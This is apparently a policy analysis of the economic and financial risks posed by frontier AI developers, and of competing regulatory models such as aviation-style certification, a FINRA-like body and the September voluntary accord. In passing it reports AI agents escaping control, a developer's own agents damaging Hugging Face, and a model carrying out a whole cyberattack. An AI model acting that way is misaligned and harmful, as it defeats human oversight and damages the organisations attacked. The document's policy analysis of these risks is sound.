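AI developers share suppliers. Rodríguez Fernández cites 2025 estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about 64 per cent of the world's cloud market, and that Nvidia makes about 92 per cent of the graphics chips in data centres. If a bank pays two developers for models, both models may therefore run in the same cloud company's data centres.

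### How easily users could switch

OpenAI's share of business use halved from 50 per cent in 2023, but the market was growing fast, so the fall is weak evidence that customers change supplier easily. If total use quadrupled, OpenAI could have doubled its sales while its share halved, without losing any customers. In the Menlo survey, only 11 per cent of respondents had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Some of those who stayed may have been satisfied, so the survey does not measure how many could have left in an emergency.

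If an AI developer failed, its rivals might not have enough computing capacity to serve its customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) explains that Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter of 2026, demand exceeded the capacity it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. If ordinary growth can exhaust a developer's capacity, the developer would find it harder to serve a failed rival's customers arriving in a single week.

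The effects of a failure depend partly on its cause. If a developer goes bankrupt, its data centres still exist and rivals may be able to rent them, whereas if a cloud company's data centres fail, the computing capacity is lost along with the service.

Customers could also run an open-weight model on computers they control. The model would keep working whatever happened to its developer, but few customers have done this. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6 per cent of consumers who used AI used open models, and payment data showing that fewer than 6 per cent of businesses paid for platforms associated with them. Use of open models is growing much faster on platforms that direct requests to the cheapest suitable model, but these platforms' customers tend to be unusually skilled.

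Drills would provide the best evidence of dependence on AI developers. A regulator could ask 50 banks to stop using their main AI supplier's services for a weekend and record what stopped working. No published survey includes results from such a drill.

### Whether a large developer could go bankrupt

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November. In the first nine months of 2026, it had revenue of $33.2 billion and a net loss of $104 billion (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). An accounting adjustment related to its financing made up $94 billion of that loss. Its operating loss, a better measure of how the business is doing, was $1.3 billion (TheWrap, *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*, 2026).

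Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that more than $70 billion falls due within a year, more than $450 billion by 2030, and another $450 billion by 2045. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), Anthropic had about $230 billion in cash after its share sale.

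By a rough calculation, if revenue stayed at its latest level of $17 billion a quarter for the next four years, Anthropic would take in $272 billion. With its cash, it would have $502 billion, enough to pay the $450 billion and leave about $50 billion for staff and everything else. If revenue halved immediately and stayed there, it would have $366 billion and fall at least $84 billion short, though it would probably try to borrow or renegotiate before then. Revenue has been growing very fast, so bankruptcy looks unlikely in the next year or two, but the later payments depend on sales that nobody can forecast well.

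OpenAI was losing far more relative to its revenue in 2025. Its leaked accounts for that year show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion (summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). Nearly half of its costs were payments to Microsoft, which is also a large shareholder. OpenAI told investors this autumn that its revenue had since reached $50 billion a year (The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026)).

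Suppliers invest in Anthropic too. Nvidia, Microsoft and Google helped lead a $26 billion private share sale alongside the public one. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. Those two companies are also among its largest shareholders, so they would lose both as suppliers and as investors if it failed.

*The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, from the think tank New Consensus, calls it "round-tripping" when suppliers invest in AI start-ups that then buy from them, and argues that much of the start-ups' revenue growth is artificial. This criticism applies better to the suppliers. When Google invests in Anthropic and Anthropic rents Google's computers, Google's sales rise without any new demand from the public. Businesses' payments to use Claude are ordinary revenue, although some of those businesses are also spending investors' money.

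The wider industry is borrowing heavily. NDTV Profit's *AI Debt, Iran Conflict Can Deepen Financial Market Risks, BoE Warns* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that companies had issued about $450 billion of AI-related debt worldwide, roughly double the 2025 level. Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, a Swedish report on the ECB's November review, adds that big technology companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in June. The ECB also noted that much of the debt will outlast the chips it pays for. If a company borrows for ten years to buy chips that are useful for five, its lenders will have almost no collateral for the last five years of the loan.

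Direct lending by European banks to the AI supply chain is small. By June, they had committed €24.3 billion to 165 companies, according to UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area*. The ECB considers the banks well placed to absorb a shock and is more concerned about investment funds and other non-banks (The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026)).

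### How much of the economy rests on the AI boom

The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that, without investment in data centres and information technology, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025. Lichtenberg (2025) reported the figure in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*, and many people used it to argue that AI was holding up the whole economy.

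Furman's newer estimate, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), is much smaller, with the data centre boom having raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to work out what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP, but about three quarters of that went on imports, which do not add to US output. The extra demand also pushed up interest rates, which discouraged other investment, such as housing.

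The two figures measure different things. The 2025 calculation removed one kind of spending from the total and left everything else unchanged. The 2026 calculation also accounted for the imports that would not have arrived without that spending and the houses that people would have built instead.

Share prices matter more than construction in Furman's results. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and people who feel richer spend more. Including this extra spending doubles the boost to GDP, to 0.6 per cent. If the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which is well short of a recession. But the Fed's model does not include banks running out of money and ceasing to lend, so it cannot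 show a financial crisis.

The economy may come to depend more on AI investment. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the data centre boom will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 per cent of US GDP a year, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026). Furman puts current spending at about 2.5 per cent.

### A crash, a bankruptcy and an outage

In November investors experienced a small version of an AI crash. On 5 November the Nasdaq index fell 5.5 per cent, and the seven largest technology companies lost more than $1 trillion of market value in a day (Financial Express' *$1 trillion tech wipeout*). They lost more than $4 trillion over about six weeks, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Nvidia's share price nearly halved at its lowest point.

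But Anthropic raised $81 billion from the public in the middle of the slump, and its models kept running. The S&P 500 fell more than 11 per cent but by 1 December was within 5.3 per cent of its record (HeadTopics' *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery*). Trillions of dollars of share value can therefore disappear without bankrupting a leading developer or interrupting its service, at least if the fall is brief.

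Bankruptcy does not have to interrupt an AI developer's service. US law lets a bankrupt company keep operating under court protection while it renegotiates its debts. United Airlines kept flying for three years in bankruptcy. An AI developer would find it harder to keep operating if it had no cash and its cloud suppliers demanded immediate payment.

A well-funded developer can also have an outage, as Anthropic's withdrawal in June showed. Rescuing its shareholders would not have helped its customers.

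### The argument over a federal guarantee

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference that a government guarantee could lower the cost of borrowing to buy AI chips. Within hours, after an outcry, she said OpenAI was not seeking one. The next day David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out any federal bailout. He argued that the United States had at least five major frontier developers, so if one failed, others would take its place.

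Sam Altman also said that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that it should be allowed to fail if it made bad decisions. OpenAI then had about $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years and expected its revenue to reach more than $20 billion a year. Critics pointed to a letter from the previous month in which OpenAI had asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to data centres. The extension would be a subsidy, but it would not oblige taxpayers to pay OpenAI's debts.

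A guarantee can cost the public money even if nobody ever claims on it. Suppose a developer borrows $100 billion, and lenders see a 3 per cent chance each year that it will default and cost them half their money. They will charge about $1.5 billion a year for that risk. If they are sure that the government would repay them, they will charge nothing for it, and taxpayers will carry the risk. The developer can then borrow more cheaply and has less reason to be cautious. This can happen without a written promise, as long as lenders expect a rescue.

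Sacks's argument is convincing if a single developer fails because of its own mistakes and its rivals have spare capacity. It is much weaker if investors stop funding all five developers at once, or if the rivals are already short of computing power. In either case, a government that had promised never to pay might break its promise, as the US authorities did when they protected all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors. The promise would be easier to keep if officials had another way to keep the service running.

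### Winding up a developer without switching off its models

As a permanent solution, New Consensus has drafted a law that would let the government designate important technology companies and turn any that failed into public utilities. The government would pay only for physical assets and proven intellectual property, so shareholders would lose what they had paid for future growth. Levies on the industry would cover the cost.

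This would reduce the temptation to rescue investors, but if the government collected levies after a failure, surviving developers would have to pay just when the same slump had weakened them. Public ownership goes further than continuity requires, because customers only need the model to run until they have moved elsewhere.

Britain used a more limited method when the energy supplier Bulb failed in 2021 with about 1.5 million customers. An administrator used government loans to keep the company running, without interrupting supply, until a rival took over the customers.

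The same approach might be affordable for an AI developer. Anthropic must pay about $17.5 billion a quarter for computing over the next year, roughly what it earns from customers. Much of that computing is used to develop new models, and an administrator could stop that work. If half of the computing serves customers, running the existing models costs about $9 billion a quarter, which quarterly revenue of $17 billion would more than cover.

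The first few weeks would be the most dangerous because suppliers might cut off computing over unpaid bills, customers might leave, and the security staff who stop criminals from stealing the model might resign. A law could prevent suppliers from ending contracts during a short transition, as long as they were paid for new computing. It could also require developers to set aside enough money to operate for, say, 60 days. On the same assumptions, that would be about $6 billion for Anthropic, a small part of its cash.

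### Estimates of what a crisis would cost

Published estimates range from a few billion dollars to many trillions, mainly because they describe different events.

Rodríguez Fernández cites an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that the worst cyberattack loss a financial firm should expect in a decade had risen from about $300 million in 2017 to $2.2 billion. A large bank could survive that loss, and the figure leaves out the effects on other firms. In 2020, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that if one of the five most active US banks could not send payments for a day, the disruption would spread to 38 per cent of the banking network on average.

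In 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated that a hypothetical cyberattack on a major payment system would reduce world output by $3.5 trillion over five years, including about $1.1 trillion in the United States. This figure is an average of three versions of the scenario, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion, and it depends heavily on how severe Lloyd's assumed each version would be.

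In 2018, Lloyd's and a modelling company estimated that losing a top cloud provider for three to six days would cost US businesses between $7 billion and $15 billion. Businesses rely on the cloud much more now. No comparable estimate exists for the loss of a frontier AI developer.

The US economy produces about $92 billion a day. If a tenth of this output relied on one AI developer, and half of that tenth stopped for five days, the loss would be $23 billion. For the loss to reach $900 billion, half the economy would have to rely on the developer, and that half would have to lose 40 per cent of its output for seven weeks. An outage this expensive is hard to imagine unless it also stops payments or causes a panic.

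Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, considers a fall in US share prices that costs households $10 trillion. If people spend 2 cents less for each dollar they lose, spending drops by $200 billion, or about 0.65 per cent of GDP. In October 2025, Gita Gopinath, a former senior IMF official, estimated that a crash as severe as the dot-com bust would cost US households $20 trillion and take about two percentage points off growth.

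The Bank of England examined the effect on Britain, where few listed companies work on AI. LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026) reports the Bank's July estimate that a sharp fall in AI shares could cut British GDP by up to 2.2 per cent. According to the Greek outlet Reporter.gr's *Τράπεζα της Αγγλίας*, falling shares account for about 36 per cent of the damage and turmoil in bond markets for nearly half. The part due to shares is therefore about 0.8 per cent of GDP, close to Bivens's estimate and Furman's half a point. Most of the gap between the Bank's total and Furman's figure comes from damage outside the stock market, and the main disagreement is over how far trouble would spread there.

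A stress test of banks and funds could help settle this. In October, the Bank of England was still only considering one for AI, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

### Making insurers price imaginary disasters

Insurers have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, but Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter thinks they could still produce useful loss estimates. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying an exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance.

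Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack, and insurers estimate what it would cost them. In this year's scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and use malware against a large cloud company, whose service returns within a week. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash and the kinds of buildings it damages. All but the smallest insurers in the programme must take part, and at least 90 per cent respond. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, estimated losses exceeded $240 billion.

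For AI, the Treasury could write a scenario in which 40 banks lose a model they all use for payments. Carpenter and colleagues expect that writing it would help officials notice weaknesses they could fix immediately, and that insurers would restrain exaggerated fears because they put money behind their estimates. They accept that AI disasters could be global and set off one another, which would make them much harder to price than a plane crash.

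Insurers know most about the losses they cover, but most losses from a payment outage would be uninsured. If insurers keep excluding AI from their policies, an estimate based on claims would fall even if the danger grew. The Treasury would have to ask for an estimate of the whole economic loss and bring in banks and AI developers, which know who depends on whom.

The exercise would estimate how much a disaster would cost if it happened, but not how likely it is. *Dark Speculation*, an earlier theoretical paper (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), calls the habit of judging future dangers only by past ones the "Lucretius problem". Imaginary scenarios help by drawing attention to events that have never happened, but they cannot show how often such events will occur.

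### When regulation would pay for itself

Even without a probability, a government can work out how much good a rule would have to do. A rule that makes crises rarer is worth having if

fall in the yearly probability of a crisis > yearly cost of the rule ÷ cost of one crisis

Suppose a crisis would cost $900 billion, about 2.7 per cent of US GDP, and regulation costs $5 billion a year, including developers' compliance costs. The regulation would pay for itself if it cut the yearly probability of a crisis by about 0.56 percentage points (5 ÷ 900 ≈ 0.0056), for example from 2 per cent to 1.44 per cent.

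The table shows how far the probability would have to fall under other assumptions, in percentage points a year.

| Cost of one crisis | Regulation costs $1 billion a year | $5 billion a year | $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1.0 | 5.0 | 20 |
| $900 billion | 0.11 | 0.56 | 2.2 |
| $3.5 trillion | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| $21 trillion | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

The last row represents a full banking crisis. In a similar calculation for bank capital in 2010, the Basel Committee took 63 per cent of a year's output as the typical total cost of a crisis. That would now be about $21 trillion for the United States. If an AI failure had even a small chance of setting off such a crisis, that chance could account for most of the expected cost. Suppose nine AI crises in ten cost $400 billion and the tenth costs $21 trillion. The average is about $2.5 trillion, and 85 per cent of it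 comes from the rare case. The $5 billion system would then need to cut the probability of a crisis by only 0.2 percentage points to break even.

Whether regulation is worth its cost also depends on how likely a crisis would be without it. If a $900 billion crisis has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, the $5 billion-a-year system has to prevent about one crisis in nine to break even. At 1 per cent, it has to prevent more than half of them, and at 0.5 per cent, it would cost more than it saved even if it prevented every crisis.

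Delay could be the largest cost. If each year's new models bring $60 billion of benefits a year and regulation holds them back for a month, users lose $5 billion. This doubles the cost of the system, which would then have to cut the probability by 1.1 percentage points to break even.

Some measures, such as spare computing capacity or a plan for bankruptcy, reduce the damage from a crisis rather than its likelihood. If the chance of a $900 billion crisis is 1 per cent a year, a measure that halves the damage saves an average of $4.5 billion a year. Very cheap measures need only a small effect to justify their cost. The Treasury's terrorism insurance programme costs at most $7 million a year. An AI version of its exercise at that price would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of a $900 billion crisis by about one in 130,000.

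Governments can estimate the running cost of regulation fairly well from existing agencies. The cost of delay is less certain, because nobody knows how valuable the next models will be. Estimates of the cost of a crisis differ more than a hundredfold. Better data on switching times and spare capacity would narrow the range for outages.

The unknown inputs are the probabilities of a crisis with and without regulation. The Basel Committee could count past banking crises, which had struck a typical country every 20 to 25 years, but AI has no such record. If regulation cut the annual chance of a crisis from 2 per cent to 1.44 per cent, the average gap between crises would grow from 50 years to 69, which is too long for anyone now in office to see whether the regulation had worked.

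## Arguments over which industry's regime suits AI

Nobody can wait 50 years to find out whether a rule prevents AI crises, so companies, officials and scholars argue from industries where governments have already tried similar rules. These analogies are good evidence only if AI shares the features that made the rules work. Aircraft certification works partly because a design stays much the same for decades, engineers know how often many of the parts fail, and investigators can usually explain a crash. If an AI failure could do as much harm as a plane crash, that would be a reason to want certification, but not evidence that certification would work.

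### Aviation

Amodei (2026) argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form AI's dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have burdened developers and still missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required disclosure. Amodei thinks Mythos Preview's hacking ability has changed this, and now compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design them badly. He argues that a frontier model should have to pass tests and audits, as an aircraft does, and that the government should block or reverse its release if it fails.

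Anthropic's June framework would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test their models for four dangers, including hacking and biological weapons.

Anthropic's framework is less like aviation law than Amodei's comparison suggests. A manufacturer cannot sell an aircraft until the FAA has approved the design, and the FAA can ground a fleet on its own judgement. The agency Anthropic proposes could act only if a test was missing or an evaluator had given a warning. Legislators could also make it go to court for every fine, ban or restriction, with temporary orders for emergencies. These limits would protect developers from arbitrary officials, but they could leave the agency unable to act if its own staff noticed a danger that the evaluator had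 missed.

Engineers can calculate the failure rate of an aircraft part, but nobody can do this for an AI model. A regulator that relies on tests could therefore block models that fail them, but it could not promise the public a level of safety close to that of flying.

Aircraft also change slowly. A one-year review takes up about 3 per cent of the life of a design that sells for 30 years. A developer may replace an AI model after six months, so even a 30-day review takes up a sixth of the model's life. But the delays don't accumulate, because the developer can work on the next model during the review. If every model arrives 30 days late, users are always 30 days behind.

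Anthropic later offered Congress a narrower version. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft from October under which the government could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order. An "imminent" risk is much harder to prove than the "significant risk" in the June framework. A model with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $10 billion a year, but a judge might well decide that the disaster was not imminent.

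Amodei's most recent proposals, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), go further still, adding evaluators who work inside the company and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) reports that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. It also quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

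OpenAI published its own plan eight days before Anthropic's framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, which makes the plan closer to an audit than to aircraft certification. By September OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules, including evaluation before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

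### Medicines

Drug approval has an advantage over disclosure laws because it forces companies to produce evidence from trials. But each trial tests whether one drug helps patients with one condition. Ball objects that a single licensing body could not assess a general-purpose technology this way. The same model can write a will, diagnose a rash and approve a payment, and no agency has experts in all of its uses.

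Drug law suggests a partial answer. The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, and doctors may then prescribe it for others at their own professional risk. An AI regulator could similarly examine a model for a few severe dangers and leave the rest to courts, medical regulators and bank supervisors. Ball's objection is therefore strong against a licence that covers every harm, but much weaker against one limited to the four dangers on Anthropic's list. A bank supervisor would be better placed than a general AI agency to decide whether a model should approve payments, because the danger depends on what the bank would do if the model stopped working.

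Ball also objects that such a body would concentrate power. An agency that can refuse any model controls a tool that people use for journalism, research and political campaigns, so officials could favour friendly companies or demand changes unrelated to safety. The administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and restricted its models in June. OpenAI significantly changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that both companies considered the government's actions excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. These actions don't prove a political motive, but one would be hard to rule out when officials publish no standard and explain little.

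Supporters of licensing can draw the opposite lesson, since all this happened without a licensing law. A statute could make officials apply the same standard to every model of similar ability and let developers appeal quickly to a court, as Anthropic's framework proposes. Its effect on political misuse would depend on whether the new procedure replaced the government's existing powers or added to them. Anthropic's October draft would replace them by forbidding any other department to suspend a model.

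### Finance

Bank supervisors watch the whole bank instead of approving each loan. The legal scholar Peter Wills has argued for supervising frontier developers in a similar way. Much of the danger arises inside the company before it releases anything, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A supervisor can also change what it looks for without waiting for new legislation.

Supervisors can still fail to act on what they know. The Federal Reserve's own review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. Discretion also makes capture easier, because a supervisor who quietly decides not to pursue a problem leaves little for outsiders to criticise.

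In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan also argued for regulating companies instead of individual models. The rules could apply to companies that spend above a set amount on AI research, such as $1 billion a year. This would cover models that a developer uses only internally, and it would spare a small company that trains one large model. It would miss a cheap but dangerous model from a company below the threshold, though a separate threshold based on tests of the model's abilities could cover that case.

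Regulating companies rather than models has a further advantage for systemic economic risk, because testing a model would not reveal a company's debts, spare computing capacity or bankruptcy plans. A rule on continuity of service would still need to select companies by their number of critical customers rather than their research spending.

### The plan for an industry-run regulator

Another proposal, made by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis in July, would create an AI regulator similar to FINRA. FINRA is the US brokers' own regulator, and it can fine or expel its members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026), the industry would pay for the AI body, technical experts would staff it, and the US government would oversee it. It would review models before release and coordinate an industry-wide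 response if serious risks appeared.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, in which the new regulator would report to the SEC. Eastland and Cook report that the plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies frustrated by the government's inconsistency. A body funded by industry could pay enough to attract people who understand frontier models, which a government agency would struggle to do.

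But FINRA differs from the proposed body in two important ways. It mostly regulates how brokers behave and generally does little to vet investment products before they go on sale, as Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call* notes, so it offers little evidence that an industry body can judge whether a new product is safe. It also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can usually risk offending one of them. If five AI developers shared the proposed body's costs equally, each would provide a fifth of its budget, and a decision against one would benefit its four competitors.

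Giving a private body public powers also raises a constitutional problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC could review the decision, because a private organisation would otherwise be using government power without supervision. A private AI regulator that could keep a model off the market would face the same challenge. If the SEC had to review each decision, it would need its own AI experts, which would remove much of the reason for creating a private body.

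Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulation but argues that it cannot replace public oversight. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and other campaign groups took a similar view in a September letter to Senate leaders. They want the government to set binding standards, independent auditors to examine models, and states to remain free to go further.

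Mark Zuckerberg of Meta attacked the plan from the other side, including in a telephone call with President Trump in August. In an essay that month, he wrote that delaying a model by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China. As a rough guide to the scale, AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, so a month would be between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. But a review before release delays only the release, and the developer can use the model in its own research in the meantime.

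The plan then slowed. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft order to create the body. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by early September they were choosing between two industry-run options, a FINRA-style regulator and a voluntary scheme modelled on film ratings. The administration had created neither by early December.

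Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* describes an earlier retreat. In May the White House adviser David Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap an order that would have subjected models to an extended government review. Bessent was unhappy, partly because of the danger that AI-led cyberattacks posed to banks.

### The voluntary accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies announced a one-page accord instead. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised four layers of checks:

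- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports

Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement.

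*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) compares the pact with the voluntary pledges that many of the same companies made in 2023, which did not prevent this summer's escapes by AI agents. The new pact goes further in one respect, because companies agreed to let outside experts work inside them and raise the alarm. Sanger also observes that developers need more government approvals for a data centre than for the models that run in it.

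At a meeting on 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Missing these dates would be a clear failure, but meeting them would be only weak evidence that the accord works, since a company can hire an auditor on time and still ignore the auditor's advice. None of the four layers deals with banks' dependence on a model or with a developer's debts.

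Amodei signed the accord but evidently does not think it is enough. Two months later, he warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### Nuclear power

People who compare AI with nuclear technology often confuse two regimes, one that licenses reactors to prevent meltdowns and one that stops countries from acquiring weapons. The second depends on a physical bottleneck. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make, and inspectors can weigh what a country has declared. If 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium go missing, roughly enough for a bomb, inspectors will find less than the country declared. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so a similar inventory would not reveal the copy.

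Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI has no bottleneck equivalent to uranium, because the main techniques are public and rivals can match the best models within months. Even with that bottleneck, nuclear control has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. A comparable effort for AI would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps what researchers may publish.

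Advanced chips are a partial bottleneck because training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of them. Export controls can therefore slow a rival's training, but they cannot recall a model that its developer has already published, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

A reactor is easy to license because it is large, stays in one place and takes years to build. A big data centre shares these features, so a government could license large training runs within its borders. The government's control would weaken once the model left the data centre.

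### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society more resilient to attacks than restrict what developers release. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on expected harm before anyone has demonstrated it, restricts people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

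The June order against Anthropic had all three marks of an extraordinary measure: officials acted before any known attack, the burden fell on a developer and its customers instead of on criminals, and Congress had no say. A licensing law would have only the first two, because Congress would have voted for it. A law requiring banks to keep a second model ready would have only the first, because Congress would have passed it and the burden would fall on the banks whose own choices create the danger. The second mark is also missing when a developer's own agents cause the damage, as at Hugging Face. The objection to extraordinary measures is therefore strongest where criminals misuse a model and weakest where the risk comes from dependence or a developer's carelessness.

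Kapoor and Narayanan cite the precedent of fuzzers, programs that find software flaws by trying huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long been far better than people at finding some kinds of flaw, and anyone can download them. Governments did not ban them, and they became mainly a tool for defence, because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do. The US government tried to restrict encryption but later gave up, and encryption went on to make online banking possible.

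These are fair warnings against assuming that a dangerous tool must be restricted. But the fuzzer precedent covers only part of what frontier models can do, because a fuzzer only finds flaws and GPT-6.2 Astra carried out a whole attack for $168. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage before defences improved, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from AI.

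Resilience also has a political weakness, which they acknowledge. It requires legislators, agencies, software companies and thousands of local organisations to act, while a president can restrict a developer with a single order. They blame the neglect of resilience on the US government's difficulty with ordinary policymaking. If that difficulty persists, a strategy that relies mainly on resilience could fail as badly as one that relies on restrictions.

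Anthropic's framework combines resilience measures with rules for developers. It calls for governments to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as they do now and to process each within seven days. It also calls for a reserve of control equipment for electricity and water companies. Another measure is a map of the AI services and software that the most organisations rely on, which bears directly on economic dependence.

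Whether restricting a dangerous model and funding defenders are alternatives depends on the rule. A temporary restriction does more good when defenders use the time well, and very little when they don't. Suppose a rule keeps a model from attackers for six months. If defenders repair 5 per cent of vulnerable systems a month, they repair 30 per cent before attacks begin. If better funding doubles that rate, they repair 60 per cent, and the delay does twice as much good.

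Good resilience makes short delays more useful, but it can make expensive permanent restrictions harder to justify. If backups halve the cost of a crisis from $900 billion to $450 billion, a permanent rule that costs $5 billion a year has to cut the yearly probability of a crisis by 1.1 percentage points to break even, instead of 0.56.

### Private certification in return for protection from lawsuits

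Ball's plan for private overseers resembles FINRA in some ways, but developers would choose whether to join and could pick their overseer. Competition might encourage overseers to find cheaper and better ways to make models safe, but it might also encourage leniency.

Suppose protection from lawsuits is worth $200 million a year to a developer, and two overseers offer the same protection. The strict one would require $150 million of safety work and the lenient one $20 million, so the developer saves $130 million a year by choosing the lenient one. Ball would have the government revoke the authority of overseers that do a bad job, but it may not identify them until something goes wrong. Anthropic's framework suggests rating evaluators and assigning the best ones to developers at random, which would stop developers from choosing lenient ones. Under the framework, unlike under Ball's proposal,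 obeying the rules would not protect a developer from liability.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also rejects it. He told a House committee in September that the best guarantee of safety is for developers to be liable for what they build (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). That is much too optimistic for systemic losses, because most victims of a payment outage cannot sue the developer. For the same reason, a developer would gain little by accepting stricter continuity rules under Ball's plan.

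### What the companies stand to gain

Most of these proposals would help the companies that make them. Anthropic's October draft would have prevented an order like the one the company received in June, and would override some state laws. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI. A regulator that the industry funds and helps design would give Google more influence than a government agency would. Meta wants to release models without waiting.

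Rules can also keep out competitors. If compliance costs $50 million a year, it takes 0.1 per cent of revenue from a developer that earns $50 billion but 10 per cent from one that earns $500 million. Anthropic's thresholds would spare most smaller companies, so the burden relative to revenue would be heaviest for challengers that had just grown large enough for the rules to apply. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to obtain rules that protect them like a "moat", and Bessent has warned of regulatory capture. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture.

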